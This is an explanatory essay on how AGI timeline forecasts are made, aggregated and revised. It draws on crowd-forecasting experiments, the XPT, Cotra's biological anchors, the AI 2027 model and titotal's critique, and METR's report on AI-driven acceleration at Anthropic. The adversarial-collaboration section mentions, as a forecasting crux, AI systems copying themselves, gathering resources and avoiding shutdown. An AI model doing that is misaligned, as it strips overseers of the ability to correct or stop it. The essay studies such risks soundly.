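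Many people don't see that averaging forecasts can cancel out some of their errors. Mannes and colleagues told 96 adults about a committee of five people who forecast film attendance, with typical errors of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. When asked how large the error would be if someone averaged all five forecasts, 67 of the adults answered 30. That would be right only if all five forecasters always erred in the same direction.

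Mannes and colleagues then compared ways of using a group's answers. They collected about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and about 28,000 forecasts that professional economists made six months ahead between 1969 and 2009. The table shows how much smaller each method's error was than the typical member's. The small crowds had two to ten people, and the figures are averages over those sizes.

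| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economists' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average everyone | 37% | 21% |
| Follow the person who was best last time | 12% | 15% |
| Follow the person with the best record so far | 25% | 10% |
| Average a small crowd that did best last time | 34% | 26% |
| Average a small crowd with the best record so far | 42% | 24% |

Averaging everyone did better than following the best individual in both datasets, because a good record is partly luck. In the second half of 2005, Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel. Over the next six months, his forecasts for economic growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd.

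Mannes and colleagues let 80 students choose which of eleven economists' interest-rate forecasts to rely on. Students who had to choose between one economist and the average of all eleven picked one economist 80% of the time. Students who could also pick any subset did so 59% of the time, most often choosing two economists, and their forecasts were slightly more accurate than the first group's. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by always averaging all eleven.

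Averaging left 63% of the typical individual's error in the laboratory and 79% among the economists. One likely reason for the difference is that economists work from the same data and so make similar mistakes. If everyone's errors are equally large and have a correlation of *r*, the average of a large panel has an error about √*r* times as large as a typical member's. On that assumption, the correlation was very roughly 0.4 in the laboratory and 0.6 among the economists.

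Scores on short-range forecasts may not identify the best forecasters of AGI dates. But choosing a small group by those scores would lose little accuracy even if the scores turned out to be irrelevant. If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.6, five experts provide as much information as 1.5 independent ones and 300 provide as much as 1.7, so the large panel's error would be only about 6% smaller.

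### Seeing other people's answers

The benefit of averaging depends on people making different mistakes, and seeing one another's answers may make their mistakes more alike. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested this on 144 students in Zurich, who answered each factual question, such as the length of a border, five times. Between rounds, some learned nothing about the others' answers, some saw the group's average and some saw everyone's answers.

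Lorenz and colleagues found that seeing other answers made the groups less diverse without making them more accurate. As the answers drew together, the truth often ended up near the edge of their range or outside it, so anyone relying on the range would be misled. The participants also became more confident after they converged, although their answers had not improved. Forecasters who see one another's AGI dates could converge in the same way.

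Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, reached a more hopeful result with 1,360 people online. They randomly assigned participants to a control group, a decentralised network in which everyone saw the answers of the same number of others, or a centralised network in which everyone saw the answers of a single central person. Answers became more similar in both kinds of network, but the decentralised groups' average also became more accurate. The centralised groups moved toward the central person's answer, which helped only when this brought their average closer to the truth.

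A group's average can improve even when its members only see one another's numbers, because the most accurate people tend to move least, as Yaniv found. The Suez Canal, for example, opened in 1869. Suppose a well-informed person says 1880 and a less informed one says 1930, so their average, 1905, is 36 years late. With the weights from Yaniv's first study, the first moves 20% of the way toward the second, to 1890, and the second moves 33% of the way toward the first, to about 1913. Their new average is about 1902, roughly three years closer to the truth.

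This depends on stubbornness being a sign of knowledge. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes treating it as one, but also warns that if a crowd starts out biased, exchanging answers concentrates everyone around the wrong value. In debates about AGI, people may refuse to change their estimates because they know more, or because they have staked their careers on an early or late date.

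Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tried to explain the conflicting results. They reanalysed four experiments, with 2,885 people in 99 groups, and found that the effect of social influence depended on how the first guesses were distributed. Groups did better when everyone had equal influence if the guesses were roughly symmetrical, but better when some people had more influence if most guesses were low and a few were enormous.

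Forecasts of AGI often have that second shape. Suppose five forecasters expect waits of 4, 9, 14, 24 and 474 years. The average is 105 years because of the one very long forecast. If a randomly chosen leader gets a third of the weight and all five members share the rest equally, the group's answer drops to between 71 and 78 years in four cases out of five and rises to 228 in the fifth. When the true wait is 20 years, a leader therefore usually makes the group's answer more accurate.

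This is a poor argument for letting a few prominent people lead opinion on AGI. In Almaatouq and colleagues' model, everyone is equally likely to become the leader, but in public debate, confident people with striking forecasts probably attract more attention. Taking the median, 14 years, also removes the effect of the 474-year answer without giving anyone extra influence.

People are bad at noticing when agreement is uninformative. *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) found that people could be more confident in their less accurate judgements, because they undervalued independent opinions that conflicted and trusted opinions that agreed only because of how they had been selected. Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes a related experiment, in which Soll and his colleagues asked people to rate teams of consultants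 who would forecast a company's value. People who saw only the consultants' backgrounds preferred diverse teams, while those who saw only the forecasts preferred teams whose members agreed, which were usually less diverse.

Forecasters can also create the agreement by including their own estimate when they ask for advice. In another of Soll's experiments, participants chose how to ask someone the height of a Chicago building, and 40% chose a question that included their own estimate. Among those who wanted to look competent, the share was three quarters. An AGI forecaster makes the same mistake when she sends colleagues a draft with her median date in the first paragraph.

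### Delphi rounds, debates and teams

The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, is meant to keep the benefits of exchanging opinions while avoiding the social pressure. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, a moderator sends them a summary of everyone's answers, often with reasons, and they answer again, usually for two or more rounds. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of independent answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with groups that met and talked freely, Delphi groups were more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two.

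Those counts are encouraging, but they don't measure the size of the improvement, and many of the experiments used students and almanac questions. One large test of Delphi on long-range forecasts was much less favourable. Nearly all of Mullins's expert forecasts came from a 1964 RAND Delphi study, and they succeeded less often than random guesses would have.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether open discussion is better or worse than exchanging numerical estimates. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) attributes this disagreement to the assumption that one method must always be better. In a Delphi exercise, everyone has fairly equal influence, while talkative people have more influence in an open discussion. The reasoning of Almaatouq and colleagues implies that either method can do better, depending on how skewed the first guesses are.

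Discussion also lets people exchange reasons, which a number can't convey. In a 2018 experiment by Joaquín Navajas and colleagues, a crowd of more than 5,000 people in Buenos Aires first answered general-knowledge questions alone, and some then discussed them in groups of five. Averaging the agreed answers of four groups was more accurate than averaging the whole crowd's first answers. The psychologist Tom Stafford calls the result compelling but wants another team to replicate it. In *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, he notes that each group had only a minute per question, and that the live event gives little insight into what the groups did.

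The best evidence on real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran for the US intelligence agencies' forecasting tournament of 2011–2015. They randomly assigned thousands of volunteers to work alone or in online teams, and to receive training or none. The training took less than an hour and covered reference classes, common biases and how to average several estimates. It improved Brier scores by 6–11% in each of the four years. Team members shared information and criticised one another's reasoning but could still submit their own forecasts. Tetlock later put their advantage over lone forecasters in the first year at 23%. Grouping the top 2% of forecasters in elite teams improved accuracy further.

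These results seem to conflict with those of Lorenz and colleagues, but the conditions were quite different. The Zurich students saw only numbers and couldn't look anything up, while the tournament's teams had weeks to find news and learned their scores as questions resolved. Most questions resolved within a year, so a team that had talked itself into an error would soon find out. A team discussing the date of AGI may get no such correction for decades.

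### Answering to an audience

In 1999 Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments on accountability and concluded that having to explain a judgment often doesn't make people think harder. Accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it, and when the audience is well informed, has views they don't know, and cares about both accuracy and how they reached their answer.

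People who have to explain their judgments to an audience whose views they know tend to shift toward those views, because an acceptable answer is easier to defend. If people commit to a judgment and only then learn that they will have to explain it, they look for reasons why they were right. Accountability can also make some biases worse, for instance when people who want to seem thorough give weight to irrelevant details.

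Rewards can have a similar effect. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* reports that groups decided worse when their members' incentives were self-serving, because the members conformed more. A forecaster whose reputation depends on not looking foolish may be safer near the consensus, because if she is wrong, others will be too. Someone who sells dramatic forecasts has an incentive to depart from the consensus. In both cases, how much the audience cares about accuracy matters more than the fact that people are watching.

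To benefit from accountability, a forecaster should therefore know before she chooses her AGI date that she will have to explain it, and she should choose critics whose opinions she can't guess. Most AGI forecasters, however, know very well what their colleagues and readers think.

### Debates about AI

The XPT combined many of these methods. Over four months, participants explained their forecasts in writing and refined them in four stages. They forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers gave prizes for explanations that helped others make better forecasts.

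Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" on the long-range questions. It rewards participants for predicting what another skilled group will say, on the theory that the best way to do so is to work out the right answer. That theory is reasonable if both groups are trying to find the truth without communicating, but weaker if both know the conventional view, because repeating it may also score well.

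*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports how the standard deviation of the forecasts, a measure of their spread, changed during the tournament. One question asked when a single AI system would pass a two-hour conversation test against probing judges, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult video game. Another asked whether Nick Bostrom would say that AGI exists. The table shows the changes.

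| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the AI system described above | fell 38% | rose 35% |
| Whether Bostrom says that AGI exists | fell 42% | rose 207% |

The superforecasters' estimates moved closer together, while the AI experts' moved further apart. The superforecasters' final median date for the AI system was 2060, and the AI experts' was 2046. But only nine AI experts answered that question and five answered the other, so one or two people changing their minds could have caused the whole increase in the experts' spread. The superforecasters' results are more reliable because more than 30 of them answered the first question.

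The superforecasters' convergence doesn't show that they learned anything. They underestimated AI progress even as they converged, and Lorenz's students also converged without becoming more accurate. Some of the superforecasters' evidence was second-hand, since teams explained their forecasts partly by citing Cotra's and Karnofsky's estimates, or by noting that other forecasts had recently shifted to earlier dates.

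Four months of argument also did not make the participants' views consistent. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, by the end of 2072. Among the experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The survey did not reward accuracy, and some people may have answered quickly. Still, the answers resemble those of the AI researchers whose dates depended on how the question was worded.

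Neither group moved the other much on the risk of catastrophe from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute followed up with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why, and published the results in 2024. It recruited 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the worried participants, who were all experts in the field, and 0.12% among the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters.

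The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions should close the gap between the two groups by about one percentage point out of twenty, or 5%. The groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction or a very large fall in population or wellbeing in that time.

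Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things would happen. The two groups had read each other's arguments, but their estimates for this century still differed by a factor of more than 100. Sarma and colleagues describe the same pattern in AI companies, where people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Sharing information can't close a gap that comes from interpreting the same information differently. The institute also picked these 22 people because they disagreed, so we can't tell from them how often ordinary forecasters change their minds.

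### From the Suez Canal to AGI

Some of the laboratory results carry over to AGI dates better than others. The advantage of averaging forecasts, compared with picking one forecaster at random, follows from arithmetic, so it applies to a single unprecedented event as well as to a question about the Suez Canal. The guarantee is modest, because if every forecaster's date is at least 20 years too late, their average is too.

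The gain in accuracy from taking advice is less likely to carry over to AGI forecasting. In Yaniv's third study, 76 people received advice that a computer generated by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years from their own first answers, so it contained no information about the event. Their average error barely changed, from 65.6 to 63.4 years. The advice in his first two studies had helped because it came from people who knew something about history. No experiment has established whether today's AGI forecasters know something about the arrival date beyond what everyone can see in public benchmark results.

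His participants could also partly tell good advice from bad. They gave more weight to the invented advice when it pointed toward the truth, presumably because they remembered something that supported it. Forecasters have no memory of AGI's arrival, so they may give more weight to advice that fits what they already believe.

Economists' six-month forecasts are a closer comparison to AI forecasts than estimates of historical dates are, because the economists were predicting events that hadn't happened yet. Averaging still helped, though less than in the laboratory. But six months is much shorter than the several decades that AI forecasts can cover, and the economists had long series of past data on the quantities they were forecasting.

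LEAP's organisers could test some of this on AI forecasts by showing a randomly chosen half of their panel the group's previous answers before a new round and hiding them from the other half. Comparing the two halves on questions that resolve within a year or two would show whether seeing the answers makes forecasts about AI more accurate or only more alike. Comparing their long-range forecasts would show how much of the panel's agreement on a date comes from members seeing one another's answers.

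## Published estimates and what their critics changed

Nobody has run an experiment on whether criticism improves forecasts of AGI. The closest evidence comes from a few forecasters who published their dates along with their reasoning, and sometimes their code, so that critics could examine them. Critics can get an error fixed, get a misleading description reworded, or persuade a forecaster to change the date. Persuasion is the hardest to establish, because forecasters also change their dates when AI improves faster or slower than they expected.

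### Biological anchors

In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, posted a draft of her biological anchors report and asked for comments. She used six comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. One was the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. Another was the computation done by all animal nervous systems over evolution, about 10⁴¹. Three assumed a neural network about as large as the brain and differed in the length of the tasks it would train on. The last based the network's size on the amount of information in the human genome. She gave each comparison a weight and assigned 10% to the chance that none of these amounts would be enough.

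Cotra then assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that the largest training budget would double every two years until it neared 1% of the American economy. While these trends last, the ratio of affordable computing to the computing needed doubles about 1.3 times a year (1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2). If her estimate of the requirement were a thousand times (ten doublings) too high, her date would be only about eight years too late. But the brain and evolution figures are 56 doublings apart, which is more than 40 years of progress at that rate. Her overall median was about 2050.

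In December 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that these biological quantities had no bearing on when advanced AI would arrive, because a machine that works differently from a brain may need far more or far less computing. He compared the report with a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by about 2010. He was also suspicious of the report's 2050 date because AI forecasts often predict a wait of thirty years, and he thought advanced AI would arrive sooner.

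Karnofsky replied that the anchors were more useful as rough upper limits than as a point estimate. In a review later in 2022, Jennifer Lin questioned that use too. A developer trying to find AGI by repeating evolution's search would have to know which kinds of program to search through. Lin argued that nobody can describe a set of programs that contains AGI and is practical to search, so even as much computing as evolution used may not be enough. She also doubted that the AI designs of 2022 would reach AGI simply by getting larger. Her objections suggest later dates than Cotra's, while Yudkowsky argued for earlier ones.

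In August 2022, before Lin's review circulated, Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and raised her chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She now had a lower bar in mind, AI that could automate most scientific research, and she thought such AI would speed up its own development. She had also become more confident that training on short tasks might be enough, and progress had been faster than she expected in some areas, including mathematics. Slower growth in spending only partly offset these reasons for an earlier date.

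None of these reasons was Yudkowsky's main objection, though the new date was closer to his view. The lower bar would have moved the date even if Cotra had learned nothing new about AI. Because she had published her model, readers could see which assumptions had changed and others could build on it. Davidson used its brain and evolution figures in his own report the next year.

### Review before publication

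The effect of criticism on Davidson's report is harder to assess, because outside academics reviewed it before most readers saw it. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, but readers do not know what it would have been without the reviews. The reviewers could check whether his formula followed from its assumptions, but the forecast depends mostly on his first-trial probability, which they could not check against any record of AGI arriving.

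Publishing the formula had a clearer benefit, because it lets anyone catch the mistake in Epoch AI's guide. The guide needed correcting, but Davidson's date did not change.

### AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. The story came with five research supplements and code. The forecasters' medians were later than 2027. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and the timelines supplement included an outside group's median of 2032 for a "superhuman coder", a milestone that comes before AGI. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

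The supplement used two methods to forecast that milestone. The simpler one extended METR's time horizon, starting from 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. The forecasters then chose how long a task a superhuman coder should be able to do. Lifland chose ten years of work, and a co-author chose a month and a half. Each gave roughly 40% to steady growth, with the time horizon doubling about every four and a half months, and roughly 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. On the second curve, *n* doublings take

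4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months.

Even infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The table compares the two curves, counting a year as 2,000 working hours and leaving out any extra speed-up from AI doing research.

| Starting time horizon and target | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
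| 15 billionths of a second to 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |

The authors preferred a longer method, which began with the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. It then extended the time horizon to a lower target and added six gaps, such as the step from small software projects to large ones, whose lengths the forecasters estimated by judgement. With middle values, extending the time horizon took about 18 months and crossing the gaps took about 24.

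The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the supplement in June 2025, objecting mainly to the accelerating curve. One reader had tried the simulation with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and its median date was still 2035. The forecast changed so little when today's AI was assumed to be billions of times weaker because it depended mostly on the shape of the curve. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal drew another accelerating curve that fitted them equally well. The two curves gave very different time horizons for 2030, one infinite and the other a few months.

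Titotal found that even the "exponential" case accelerated, because the code added a speed-up from AI helping with research. Applied to past years, the equation for that speed-up implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had put the gain from AI assistance at only 3–30%. The supplement also fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used the forecasters' own dates instead. He first wrote that the forecasters had not listed those dates among the model's inputs, then found them in a table and apologised.

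The clearest error was a graph that readers took for the forecasting model's prediction. Its caption gave a 15% speed-up per doubling, but the forecasting model used 10%. The graph also left out the two earliest AI models, which would have made the curve fit worse, and gave the latest AI model a time horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland said the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecasting model. He then plotted actual simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that the graph didn't represent them.

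Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty. They had argued for the accelerating curve partly on the grounds that companies were releasing new models sooner after training them, but dropped this argument after titotal showed that it was evidence against acceleration. They promised to correct the graph and to say clearly that the "exponential" case also accelerates and that they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgement. They did not accept his alternative curve or his view that the model was too weak to publish, and they kept their main conclusion that superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were a serious possibility.

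Lifland had already revised the model before the critique appeared, moving the medians of the two methods to 2029 and 2030. The revised model still gave about a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. The reply first said that the critique would not significantly move the forecasters' overall median, but Lifland later added that changes made in response might. As of June 2025, the critique had led to corrections of errors and wording, but its effect on the forecast date was still unclear.

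### Later, then earlier again

In December 2025, the group published a new model that put automated coding three to five years later than the April model had. The new milestone was the "Automated Coder", the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table shows how the group's forecasts have changed since then.

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
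|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 2027 | 2027 |

Criticism probably changed a forecast date most in December 2025, when the group moved its forecast later. The group attributed most of the delay to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Titotal had attacked the equation for that speed-up, but Lifland and Kokotajlo said in June that they had not had time to study that part of his critique. They may have reached the lower estimate independently, so it is unclear whether his critique caused the delay.

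The April 2026 change came mainly from new data. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), time horizons were growing faster than the forecasters had assumed. METR had expanded its test set from 170 to 228 tasks (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), and newly tested models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

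Impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he requires of an Automated Coder from three years to one. If time horizons double steadily every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. His judgement about the new model is harder to check directly than METR's measurements.

Four months later, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded two weaknesses in the time-horizon method: nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and people disagree strongly about whether the curve accelerates. They therefore added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers at those companies work with AI.

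Their simplest uplift model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. METR had measured uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study that it thought understated the effect, since people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to about May 2029.

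The three methods gave similar dates, so relying less on the curve that titotal had criticised changed the forecast very little. The agreement is encouraging, but all three methods extend recent trends at AI companies and could fail if those trends slow. The forecasters were also very uncertain about their median dates. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

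### METR's report on Anthropic

The largest change came in November 2026, after METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *The Indian Express* reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

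METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, which implies that AI alone sped up progress about 1.7 times. Lifland and colleagues used this figure in their November update. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

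If METR is right, the model was wrong in an important way. The result would favour a rival model that had given it a 40% chance by more than ten to one. The group looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. When it kept only the simulation runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Other methods gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. The group called METR's report the biggest single reason for its change.

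Outsiders can check very little of that report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

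Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Titotal was able to download the AI 2027 code and found that it ignored a curve described in the write-up, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can examine the evidence behind the much larger change of November 2026 in the same way.

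In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic had publicly estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report, and argues that people surprised by the report should have changed their forecasts sooner. The report still added an outside check by researchers who had seen the internal data, many of whom had not expected much acceleration. According to thezvi, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

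The group's forecast is now close to the year in the title of AI 2027, but it depends on data that did not exist in 2025, so it doesn't show that critics of the original model were wrong. Even if superhuman AI researchers do arrive in 2027, the group had little evidence for the accelerating curve at the time of publication.

### LEAP's scenario question

Critics of LEAP found a problem with one of its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute had described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI could write prize-worthy novels and do years of research in days or weeks. Panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest to reality. The experts' average for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the institute reported this predicted share as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

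The share of votes an expert predicts for a scenario can differ from the probability she gives it. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. On average, she should expect the scenario to get 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%, of the votes. The table also shows the chance of rapid progress that an answer of 23% would imply for an expert with the same view of the panel.

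| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress is not rapid | Expected share, given a 23% chance | Chance implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% | 23% |
| 85% | 20% | 35% | 5% |
| 70% | 5% | 20% | 28% |

The two numbers match only under special assumptions, such as a panel that always agrees on the right answer, so the experts' true estimates of rapid progress could be higher or lower than 23%. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. It is the average in the third column under squared-error scoring, but under absolute-error scoring it is the median of the shares she expects, which is 20% in the second row.

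Yarrow Bouchard, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the problem in November 2025 but did not persuade the institute. Titotal took up the argument, and by 2 December the institute had changed its report. In the new text, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute made the same correction to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, according to a comment on the post.

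The correction fixed the description, but nobody can now tell which panelists meant their answers as a share of votes and which as a probability. One superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question and given a probability. Others probably did the same, since the scenarios ran to more than three pages and the institute's own researchers had confused the two measures.

The institute chose the unusual wording because it wanted a question that it could score in 2030, when people may still disagree about how fast progress was. Its researchers also argued that the panel's verdict would be more trustworthy than any one member's. These are good reasons to include such a question, but the institute could also have asked for each expert's own probability. The error affected one of 18 questions and left the panel's other forecasts unchanged, including its median date for AGI.

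Bouchard separately objected that even the "slow progress" scenario required very capable AI, including household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. The institute's researchers replied that panelists only had to choose the closest match, so that option also covered slower progress. They kept the scenarios but agreed to state this more clearly. Someone who expects almost no progress by 2030 therefore gives the same answer as someone who expects household robots.

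### Whether to publish a flawed model

Lifland and Kokotajlo defended AI 2027's model partly by arguing that it was the least bad one available. They thought that publishing it let readers see where the dates came from and helped others improve on it. Titotal's critique supports the case for publishing, because he could not have found the unused RE-Bench curve without the code. He replied that models in physics need strong theoretical reasons or a good match with past data before anyone relies on them, and that AI 2027's model had neither. He worried that a vivid story and an impressive-looking simulation would lead people to make major life decisions on weak evidence.

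He also drew six curves that could each be defended from METR's data. Depending on the curve, superhuman coders would arrive within a year, within ten years or never. He advised people to choose plans that would work however AI developed. One response was that such plans may not exist, since even doing nothing is a bet on how AI will develop. Someone who expects AGI in a few years might try to influence the current government, while someone who expects it in thirty years might spend a decade gaining expertise.

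Guesses shouldn't be presented as calculations, even when people have to make decisions before good forecasts exist. Lifland agreed that readers could think the timelines model relied more on measured trends than it did. He considered adding a prominent warning but hesitated because he feared that people unfamiliar with such models would dismiss the model as useless. But readers need to know which parts of a forecast are judgement to decide how much weight to give it.

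Critics also examine only some models in public. Titotal had planned to ignore AI 2027 until a video about it drew millions of views, and he then examined one of its five supplements. A less famous model with the same mistakes might never have been reviewed. One economist argued that the episode showed why such work should go to academic journals. Defenders of AI 2027 answered that the public exchange was the peer review. Journals would at least review less famous models, but they might take longer than the few months it now takes for these forecasts to change.

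Published dates can also influence other forecasters, as Cotra's and Karnofsky's did in the XPT. In August 2026, Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time for coding uplift, partly because Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought growth was slower than the surveys suggested. The three authors' forecasts are therefore not independent. In its first update of 2026, the AI Futures Project also counted predictions by researchers at AI companies as weak evidence for early dates. The team had given talks at OpenAI in 2025, so some of those researchers may already have heard its forecast.

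### Forecasts that change the event

A forecast of AGI can also change when AGI arrives. A company that believes a rival is close may spend more to get there first, and investors may fund a technology they expect to arrive soon. McCandlish similarly argued that publishing the causes of Anthropic's speed-up could help other companies go faster. METR's report came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. People worried about AI could read it as a warning, and investors as good news about the company.

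Publishing a forecast can also make the date it predicts less likely. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If publishing the forecast raises the chance of a slowdown from 10% to 30%, the overall chance of arrival in 2027 falls from 55% to 45%, even though the 60% estimate, which assumes no slowdown, is still correct.

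The group avoids part of this problem by forecasting what would happen without a substantial deliberate slowdown. This condition makes the forecast clearer but harder to score, because if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, people may disagree about whether companies slowed down so much that the forecast no longer applies. In September 2026, while METR was still working on its report, Dario Amodei called for the AI industry to slow its progress. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. Nobody can measure how much forecasts like AI 2027 influenced that debate.

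None of these cases has a control group. Cotra might have moved her median to 2040 even if she had never posted her draft, and the AI Futures Project might have built its December 2025 model without titotal's criticism. The cases people remember are also the ones in which critics found something worth reporting. Forecasters could test whether criticism makes forecasts more accurate, at least over short ranges, by using AI questions that resolve within a year. They would write a forecast and their reasons for every question, send a randomly chosen half to outside critics, submit final forecasts for all the questions, and compare the two halves' scores.
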